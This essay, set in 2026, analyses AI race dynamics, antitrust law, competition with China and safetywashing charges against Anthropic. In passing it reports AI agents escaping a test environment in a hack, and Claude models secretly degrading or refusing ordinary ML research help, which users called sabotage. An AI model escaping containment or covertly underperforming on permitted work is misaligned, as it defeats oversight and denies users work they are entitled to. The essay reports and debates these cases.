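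If the companies choose only once whether to race or slow down, verification alone does not change which choice is better for each of them. Even if an evaluator proved to Larkfield that its rival had slowed down, Larkfield would still do better by racing.

Verification can help when the companies face the same choice repeatedly. Larkfield could then promise to go slowly for as long as its rival does. A company that broke this agreement would gain one point in that round, then lose one in every later round, because both would be racing. Cheating would leave the company worse off if it expects, on average, more than one further round. But if its rival takes five rounds to notice, the cheating company gains five points before it loses any. The agreement also fails if one fast round could win the race, as some people expect of recursive self-improvement.

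A law can work even in a single round. If the government takes more than one point from any company that races, slowing becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. The penalty must be larger if the government often misses violations. If it catches only one in four, for example, the penalty must exceed four points. Evaluators make a law easier to enforce by raising the chance of catching violations.

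The game changes if racing alone brings only 2.5 points instead of 4.

| Larkfield's choice | The rival slows | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 3 | 1 |
| Race | 2.5 | 2 |

Larkfield now does best by copying its rival. If both slow down, neither gains by speeding up, so both can stay slow. But they can also get stuck racing, because neither gains by slowing alone, even though both would prefer the slower pace.

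Larkfield's best choice depends on how much it trusts its rival to slow. If the rival slows with probability *p*, Larkfield can expect 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p* points from slowing and 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 0.5*p* from racing, so slowing is better when *p* is above two thirds. Evaluators with access to both companies could provide that much confidence, so in this game verification may be enough without any penalty. Even a weak law helps, since a penalty of half a point for racing lowers the confidence Larkfield needs from two thirds to one third.

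Trust is harder when there are more companies. If Larkfield had four rivals, each with an independent 90% chance of keeping its word, the chance that all four did so would be 0.9⁴, or about 66%. That is just too low if one company racing is enough to spoil the agreement.

Evaluators should confirm that a company is keeping its promises without telling its rivals how good its next model is. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a mathematical model of an AI race, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman found that the danger can increase when teams know more about one another's capabilities. A team that learns it is slightly behind may neglect safety to catch up.

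Which game real companies are playing depends on what a company gains by racing alone. Liability, angry customers or a real fear of catastrophe would make winning less attractive. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* makes a similar point, that a race in which the winner also dies is not an ordinary arms race. Suppose racing alone brings 4 points if all goes well, but carries a 10% chance of catastrophe. If a catastrophe counts as zero, the expected score is 3.6 and racing alone is still the better choice. If it counts as minus 10, the expected score falls to 2.6, and neither company gains by racing if the other slows. (The other scores would change too, so this is only a rough guide.) An executive who says that AI might kill everyone, but that competition leaves no choice, either treats that outcome as little worse than losing the race or expects the rival to race anyway.

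### Antitrust law and the slowdown lawsuit

To slow down together, the companies may first have to deal with the Sherman Act, the American law that forbids competitors to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade. Amodei wrote in September that the US government should mediate between the companies or at least allow them to talk. The government would not have to take part in the talks, but it would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) quotes him.

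On 18 September, six days after the essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, they allege that the four companies agreed to improve their products more slowly, so that subscribers would get less for their money. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, they want an injunction and triple damages. They claim the companies made the agreement entirely in public, with Amodei's essay as the offer and the replies from Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as acceptance, and they rely on no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They cite Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the legal risk.

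Two days after the essay, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs use both statements as evidence. They also point to the July 2026 staff letter, which mentioned the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

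In their complaint, the plaintiffs do not call the safety concerns fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI "could kill us all" if private deals between powerful companies control its safety. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for rules or an exemption.

The suit faces obvious difficulties. To survive an early motion to dismiss, the plaintiffs must allege facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, because similar behavior alone does not violate the Sherman Act. Musk and Hassabis endorsed Amodei's essay without promising to do anything. The plaintiffs must also show that they lost something, but when they sued, no company had announced a joint speed limit and Anthropic's models were improving faster than before.

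But a good motive might not protect the companies if they made such an agreement. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The engineers argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was the problem. An agreement to cap how capable a model may be would do the most to slow the race, but it would be much harder to defend in court than an agreement to share methods for preventing cyberattacks.

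A waiver might protect the companies less than Amodei's phrase suggests. The Justice Department can tell a company that it does not plan to sue over a proposed arrangement, but private plaintiffs like the four subscribers could still sue. Only Congress could protect the companies fully, and only under American law. Constantin points out that Europe has no authority the companies could ask for a waiver.

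The companies may not need a waiver. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors whether the law should treat an agreed slowdown as ordinary safety cooperation or as conduct that needs special protection. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing routes leave the companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Hanley and Rao (2026) go further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and call the request for a waiver a ruse.

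The companies may also want more than Amodei asked for in public. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration called this "moat-digging", meaning that the companies were protecting themselves from competitors.

David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, gave the bluntest reply, telling Anthropic and OpenAI that they are the frontier and that the easiest way to avoid superintelligence is "for you to agree not to build it". He wrote that they should stop pretending the government must suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" (Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He added in an interview with Bloomberg that making a safe product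 is a basic duty, and that the companies seemed to be using that duty to bargain for exemptions. He was open to transparency and audit standards if the auditors were truly independent.

Sacks is right that antitrust law has never stopped a company from slowing down alone, and Anthropic did so in November without a waiver. The difficulty is with the word "agree", because if Anthropic and OpenAI agreed not to build a product, they would be doing roughly what the subscribers accuse them of. If either slowed down alone, it would risk getting the single point that a lone slow company gets in the game. Sacks's reply answers the claim that companies are not allowed to be careful, but not the claim that being careful alone is a losing move.

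He would rely on product liability instead, which makes companies pay for the harm their products do. From 9 December, EU rules treat standalone software as a product, so people harmed by defective software can claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless. Liability can turn the first game into the second by making a reckless win less valuable. It works well for ordinary damage, but a court can't collect more than a company owns, or anything at all after a catastrophe that leaves no one to sue. Amodei and Mowshowitz both want to keep liability and add regulation.

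### Competition with China

No American waiver or statute would bind a Chinese developer, and Amodei calls it essential that authoritarian states do not build powerful AI first. Anthropic makes the same case in a paper with two scenarios for 2028, saying that the countries that lead in AI can shape its rules and norms. The worry is reasonable, because a government that already censors and watches its citizens could do so far more thoroughly with better AI, and could be tempted to use force if it gained a large military lead.

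Critics question how much follows from the worry about a Chinese lead. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". Bauschard asks which capabilities a country would have to lead in, by how much and for how long, and why a slightly better model should outweigh factories, energy and alliances. Bauschard adds that if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh them, nobody should assume that the United States would still control it. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses Anthropic of an almost religious confidence in its views on China.

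The argument also assumes that the United States would lose its lead if it slowed down. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) estimates that the country has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and considers this a more important advantage than being a few months ahead in research. As AI does more of the research, computing power increasingly replaces staff, because it can run more AI researchers and experiments at once. The United States might therefore lose little speed overall by pacing its AI development.

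Parrack considers several objections, including that China might pool its computing power while American companies can't. If four American companies split the nine units equally, each would have only 2.25 units to China's one. The estimate would also become obsolete if American controls on chip exports failed.

Anthropic has long said that chips matter most. Tarun Chhabra told a Senate committee for the company that access to advanced chips, and to the tools for making them, was the most important factor the United States could control (Chhabra (2025)). Amodei made a similar argument in a 2025 statement rejecting the claim that state regulation would give China the lead. If chips decide the race, the United States can protect its lead by restricting access to them, and it has less need for its companies to move as fast as possible. Rapid American progress can also help China, because Chinese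 developers can learn from the outputs of American models or steal the models' weights.

A deal with China would remove most of the problem but would be hard to get. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should threaten to restrict trade to get a mutual one. Amodei wants safety talks while the United States keeps its export controls and its lead, so Chinese officials could reasonably see his plan as the kind of deal Salib expects them to reject. Competition with China can explain why American companies as a group keep building AI, but not why Anthropic has to stay ahead of OpenAI.

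### Benefits lost through delay

Amodei has a personal reason to want faster progress. In his September essay, he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he survived a cancer that would not have been treatable fifty years ago. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, people who would otherwise have lived will die during any delay.

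These deaths can be roughly compared with the risk. About 60 million people die each year. If powerful AI would prevent a third of those deaths, delaying it by a year would mean 20 million more deaths. A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill about 8.3 billion people, so the delay would save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of that catastrophe by more than about a quarter of a percentage point.

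Hubinger, who puts the risk above 10%, could easily think that a year of alignment research would achieve this. For someone who puts the risk at one in a million, the delay would be a terrible mistake, because even removing the risk completely would save only about 8,300 lives on average. Much of the disagreement over delay is therefore about the size of the risk and what alignment researchers could do with the time.

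The estimate of 20 million is probably too high for the kind of slowdown Amodei proposes. Doctors and biologists could keep using existing models, and new drugs would still need clinical trials, which better models would only partly shorten. The calculation also ignores future generations. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued that if their lives count equally, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. Few people would accept so long a wait, but a much weaker version of the argument would still justify a year or two.

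### Investors

Staying at the frontier takes a great deal of money. Anthropic raised $124 million in its first large funding round in 2021, according to Dubach in *Two Anthropics*. In the third quarter of 2026, it spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure, about 80 times as much. No charity could pay such bills, so a company that wants influence from the frontier has to sell products and attract investors, who expect it to grow. Dubach thinks Anthropic has reached the frontier, but that its aim of getting rivals to raise their standards now conflicts with what the company has become.

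Karpf is harsher. He accepts Amodei's warning that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but notes that Amodei's company is winning that race and has boasted of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Karpf thinks Amodei can't see that his moral concerns conflict with his self-interest, and that the public can't rely on the industry to restrain itself.

This is a good reason to check the build-it-carefully argument more strictly, though it does not make the argument false. The people who find it convincing have become very rich by acting on it, and they would have lost a fortune if they had decided that the premise about influence was wrong. Anthropic's founders chose to raise the money, and they still control most of the votes, so they can go more slowly than its investors would like.

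## Whether the warnings are marketing or a distraction

Some critics suspect that the AI companies' warnings are themselves part of the business. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, describes three versions of this suspicion and rejects them all. Critics of Anthropic often add another, safetywashing. The four charges are:

- **Advertising:** a product that could end the world must be good enough to buy.
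- **Regulatory capture:** the big companies want rules that they can afford and smaller rivals can't.
- **Safetywashing:** a reputation for safety hides the fact that a company is racing like everyone else.
- **Distraction:** talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing.

People often make several of these charges at once, but the charges don't fit together well. Those who call the warnings advertising usually think the danger is exaggerated, while those who accuse a company of safetywashing usually think the danger is real and the company is adding to it. A warning can also distract people even if everyone who repeats it is sincere.

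### Danger as a selling point

In October 2026 *MIT Technology Review* called Anthropic's public messaging a master class in "narrative capture", according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Examines Anthropic's IPO Filing and Its AI Narrative* (2026). One of its examples was a speech at an International Monetary Fund meeting in Bangkok, where the co-founder Jack Clark told economists, bankers and lawmakers that the singularity, the point at which technology outstrips its makers' abilities, had already begun. Another co-founder, Chris Olah, told Pope Leo XIV that Anthropic had found evidence of introspection in its models, and internal states that work like joy or fear. Both men made the company's product sound extraordinary, and Clark did so weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public.

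About 100 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's stock market prospectus concern risks. That is weak evidence of either marketing or fear, because American law requires companies to disclose important risks to investors, and a long list helps protect the company from lawsuits.

A warning can be true and still help sell the product. When Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking skills, it also signaled to large companies that it had a powerful tool for finding security flaws in software. Epoch AI later confirmed that the model's ability to exploit such flaws had increased sharply.

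Warnings about alignment are much worse advertising than warnings about dangerous abilities. A bank may want a model that can break into computers, so that it can test its own systems, but it will not want one that its developers can't reliably control. Admitting control problems may also help people who sue. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports new lawsuits against AI companies over loss of control. A marketing motive would therefore explain boasts about dangerous abilities better than it would explain Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

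### Rules that shut out rivals

David Sacks, a Trump adviser, is the best-known person to accuse AI companies of seeking regulatory capture by warning about AI. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulation that would damage start-ups. He blames calls to slow AI development on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a label that also covers charities and institutes whose funding depends on donors' fear of AI.

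The charge makes economic sense because a fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. Suppose a rule required audits, evaluators and legal work that cost every developer $50 million a year. Anthropic would spend less than 0.1% of its revenue on them, at its third-quarter rate, while a rival with revenue of $500 million would spend 10%. Anthropic could support such a rule out of real concern and still gain from it.

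Amodei answered Sacks with a long statement that stressed, among other things, Anthropic's support for start-ups (404 Media covered it in *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*). California's SB 53, which Anthropic backed, exempts nearly all start-ups through its revenue threshold, but it does not exempt a mid-sized company trying to catch up.

A leaked draft bill did Anthropic more damage. In October 2026 the press obtained the draft, a federal bill that the company had shared privately with a few congressional offices. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said it put ideas the company had promoted for months into legal language, and that newer ideas such as pacing were not ready. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) found this defence unsatisfactory. The bill would have overridden so much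 state law that Mowshowitz was not sure it was better than no bill.

Overriding state laws would help small developers too, so the draft suggests that Anthropic wanted convenient rules more than it wanted to shut out competitors. Six weeks later, Amodei proposed that states should be free to exceed the federal minimum in most areas. He may have listened to his critics or found that the original position was losing too much goodwill.

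Anthropic has hampered other AI developers more directly through its own products. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Claude Fable 5 switched to a less capable model when researchers used it to build their own AI. Users could not see when this happened until Anthropic changed the safeguard after complaints. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, said the company had the rule backwards, because the frontier would not advance if the lab with the best model agreed not to use it for frontier research while everyone else could.

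The argument resumed in November, when the developer Pietro Schirano complained that Claude models tried to sabotage machine learning research "at every stage". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company does not degrade such answers when a model is running, but had limited some AI research skills while training Fable 5.2 (Pearl, 2026, *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'*). Limits like these may slow recursive self-improvement outside Anthropic. But Anthropic's own researchers use its models to build the next ones, and the 14-day wait the company has accepted is a very small version of what Howard asked for.

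### Safety research that comes free with scale

People also use the word "safetywashing" to criticize research. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues asked whether popular safety tests measure anything besides general ability. They ran dozens of language models through standard capability tests and combined each model's results into one capability score. They then checked how closely scores on each safety test correlated with it.

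Scores on many safety tests, including well-known tests of truthfulness and moral knowledge, rose closely with models' general capability. A company can therefore improve its results on such a test by training a bigger model, without doing any safety work, and then announce that its models have become safer. On tests of dangerous knowledge, more capable models scored as less safe because they knew more that could help someone build a weapon.

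A safety test can still be useful when stronger models do better on it, since a model that misunderstands fewer instructions is safer in that respect. But greater capability would have brought that improvement anyway, so it is weak evidence of how seriously a company takes alignment. Ren and colleagues recommend judging safety research by progress that does not come automatically with greater capability.

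Critics apply the same idea to whole companies. In *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, Legum (2026) called the remedies in Amodei's September essay "relatively toothless" and saw no substantive sign that Anthropic was restraining its model development. That was fair in September, before the company delayed a training run.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

Dan Hendrycks, one of Ren's co-authors, directs the Center for AI Safety, which helped publish *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November 2026. The statement is the most prominent accusation of safetywashing so far. The centre's announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), says that the centre "joined" a coalition, but its newsletter says that the centre led the effort.

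The statement's signatories say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could concentrate power and escape control, "yet races to build it first". They accuse it of using safety branding to court investors, employees and the public, although it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and urge people to oppose what they see as a dangerous grab for power, which they say the company justifies by appealing to "the greater good". An introduction acknowledges that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but says the signatories single out Anthropic because no other company presents itself as an AI safety company.

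The signatories come from camps that usually attack one another. Nate Soares and the heads of several PauseAI groups think AI could kill everyone. Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. The psychologist Steven Pinker has long doubted that AI threatens humanity. Émile Torres campaigns against the ideology Torres sees behind talk of extinction, and Rumman Chowdhury works on the harms of present systems. The list also includes the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, three Fields Medalists and a former prime minister of Nepal.

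*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Hendrycks as saying, "People in this coalition disagree on almost everything." The breadth of the list shows that distrust of Anthropic extends well beyond people who fear AI, but it does not show that the signatories agree about alignment. A policy that satisfied Soares would appal Verdon. Some signatories also have commercial interests. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company, and Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face.

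The evidence supports some of the accusations better than others. Anthropic does warn about self-improving AI while telling investors that its business depends on it, and METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. In February, Anthropic did weaken its pledge to pause, but hardly "quietly", since it published the new policy and the press covered the change. The word describes the draft bill much better. Whether Anthropic is "safe" depends on the standard, because the best company in the industry may still be dangerous. Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, who lead the Future of Life Institute, for example, both signed a few months after their institute had given Anthropic the highest grade of any company.

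The organisers timed publication for the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. About 430 people had signed by the evening of the listing (Frank, 2026, *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*), and more than 1,000 had signed by 24 November. Investors were not deterred, and Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest share offering ever, plus another $26 billion privately (both sums from NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, 2026). The company was valued at $1.5 trillion initially and about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day.

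Anthropic has answered the criticism mostly in general terms. Before ringing the opening bell, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that Anthropic's systems were safe, and added, "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure." A spokesperson told Nolan that the company had tried to show that carefully built AI can succeed commercially, and to get companies to compete on safety. Neither reply addresses the lobbying or explains why the company should be trusted with self-improving AI.

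In his essay of 30 November, Amodei proposed a legal speed limit on AI self-improvement. Nolan presents the proposed waiting period as an attempt to address the critics' concerns. The wait would be enforceable only if Congress made it law.

Some of Anthropic's harshest critics take the danger more seriously than its customers do, so they are not accusing the company of inventing it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed".

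### Extinction and present harms

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that AI companies were again talking about existential risk while giving lower priority to dangers that exist today. Her main example was military AI, where "these systems are already used to kill people". She also mentioned mass surveillance, hacking incidents and the environmental effects of data centres, and said that Silicon Valley is more comfortable discussing unproven threats.

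Hacking incidents give this charge little support, because Amodei used the Hugging Face hack as a main reason to slow down. Military AI supports it better, though Anthropic's record is mixed. Early in 2026 the company refused to let the US military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, who heads the military, then announced that he would have the company labelled a supply chain risk, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*. Anthropic suffered for opposing the kind of present danger that Shoker has in mind. But it also wrote that it supports every other lawful use of AI for national security, which includes many uses that can kill people.

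Experiments have also tested whether hearing about extinction makes people care less about other harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi report three online experiments with 10,800 people. Those who read about catastrophic risks became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern. Surveys of AI researchers show a similar ranking. The experiments measured opinions, though, and a Senate committee that spends time on superintelligence still has less time for military AI.

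Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have a deeper objection that does not depend on anyone's motives. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity. Inventing a method, turning it into a product and getting people to use it are separate steps, and the last can take decades because organisations have to change how they work and move cautiously where mistakes are dangerous. They argue that this gives people time to learn from failures and keep control. They think rules built around superintelligence, such as restricting powerful models to a few trusted developers, would concentrate power and make society more fragile. They would rather make society resilient to many kinds of harm.

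AI's recent results in mathematics do not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, since a model can prove theorems long before hospitals reorganise around it. The Hugging Face hack is harder for them to answer, because the agents got out of a test at the company building them, before any organisation had adopted them. Slow adoption therefore gave no protection. Nor would it slow down a company that uses its own models to build their successors. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that better computer security would have contained the agents, and for today's models they may be right.

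### Older than the companies, and wider

Warnings about AI are older than the companies that now sell it. Turing and Wiener warned about machines escaping control when there was no AI industry. Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before he helped found OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Amodei points to his own work on AI risks in 2016, five years before Anthropic was founded. This history rules out the idea that the founders made up their fears to advertise a product, but they could still have found a commercial use for fears they already had.

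Many people who voice the concern have no product to sell. Alexander cites AI Impacts' 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics without a company affiliation. These researchers would not profit from a higher share price at Anthropic. More than half put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or higher, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research, about the same as in 2023. As in earlier rounds, the size of such estimates depends heavily on how the question is worded.

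Sacks could reply that safety charities compete for grants, and that less frightened donors give less. This is true of the Center for AI Safety, and it is a reason to check the charities' claims. But competition for grants can't explain warnings from Geoffrey Hinton, who gave up a job at Google to speak, or from a mathematician who answers a survey anonymously.

### Telling a sincere warning from a strategic one

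Sincere and insincere warnings can use the same words, so it is more useful to look at how a company acts when concern about AI risk and self-interest would lead it to make different choices.

| What to observe | A strategic warner would | A sincere warner would | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private conversation | Be calmer than in public | Be at least as worried | Coxon says that many executives express more fear in private |
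| Preferred laws | Favour rules that mainly burden others | Accept rules that bind itself | Anthropic drafted a bill that overrode state laws, then supported stronger state powers |
| Moments when warning is awkward | Go quiet | Continue | Amodei kept calling for a slowdown after Trump called the danger a hoax, but avoided a direct question about extinction |
| Its own development | Change only what costs little | Give something up before rivals do | Anthropic delayed one training run by at least six weeks |

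In September, the television journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans. Nate Soares complains in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) that Amodei changed the subject to Coxon's resignation. Amodei then said that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". Soares takes this as a lack of candour. Whatever the reason, the response fits poorly with the charge that the warnings are advertising, because someone using the danger as a sales pitch would have said yes.

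Soares sets a demanding standard for sincerity. He argues that anyone who takes on the responsibility of building superintelligence must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary. Anthropic has not done that. But people often fail to act on what they believe, as when smokers who fear cancer keep smoking, so this failure does not show that Anthropic lied about its beliefs.

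Costly acts are better evidence of a company's sincerity than words, provided one also counts what the company gained from them. Suppose an act costs a company *c* and brings it *b* in publicity, recruits and goodwill, and the added safety is worth *s* to a sincere company and nothing to an insincere one. The insincere company acts only if *b* is greater than *c*, and the sincere one acts if *b* + *s* is greater than *c*. If *b* is 3 and *s* is 4, both companies will do anything that costs less than 3 and neither will do anything that costs more than 7, so only an act that costs between 3 and 7 distinguishes the sincere company from the insincere one.

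### Holding back Mythos

*I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially but made AI safer. They included biological safeguards so strict that rivals use them against Anthropic in sales pitches. The largest sacrifice was probably the delay in releasing Mythos-class models, which Anthropic had in February but did not make generally available until June. Amodei thinks this probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

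Ordinary testing would have taken up some of those four months anyway. The restriction also brought Anthropic enormous publicity, close ties to the organisations that received early access, and a lower risk of being blamed for a wave of hacking. But a lead in AI loses value quickly, and by October Anthropic reported that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. A company that cared only about money would probably have sold the model sooner, so the restriction is fairly good evidence that Anthropic meant its warnings about hacking. It is much weaker evidence that Anthropic meant its warnings about alignment, because the danger in this case was that people would misuse the model.

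### The delay and the share price

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened on 30 November, after Amodei announced the training delay, and they kept climbing that day. The company was worth roughly $1 trillion, so the opening rise added about $70 billion, roughly 90 times the sales that a six-week delay might cost it. If Amodei had known investors would react this way, he would have had reason to announce the delay even if Anthropic had no interest in safety.

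But whether he was sincere depends on what he expected beforehand, and Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School had told NPR days earlier that investors might press the company if safety decisions hurt its business. The delay may not have caused the rise, since Monday's opening price also reflected the weekend's rumours about encryption. The shares had also fallen a long way since the first day of trading, and some investors may have bought them because they looked cheap.

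The rise does show that a safety delay need not frighten investors. The delay came 11 days after Anthropic raised its money, so it did not help sell those shares, although founders and employees still owned many shares themselves. By the costly-signal test, the delay proves little, because Anthropic gave up little and could gain a lot. If Anthropic extends the delay in January while its shares are falling and a rival has just released a stronger model, that decision will be much harder to dismiss as marketing.
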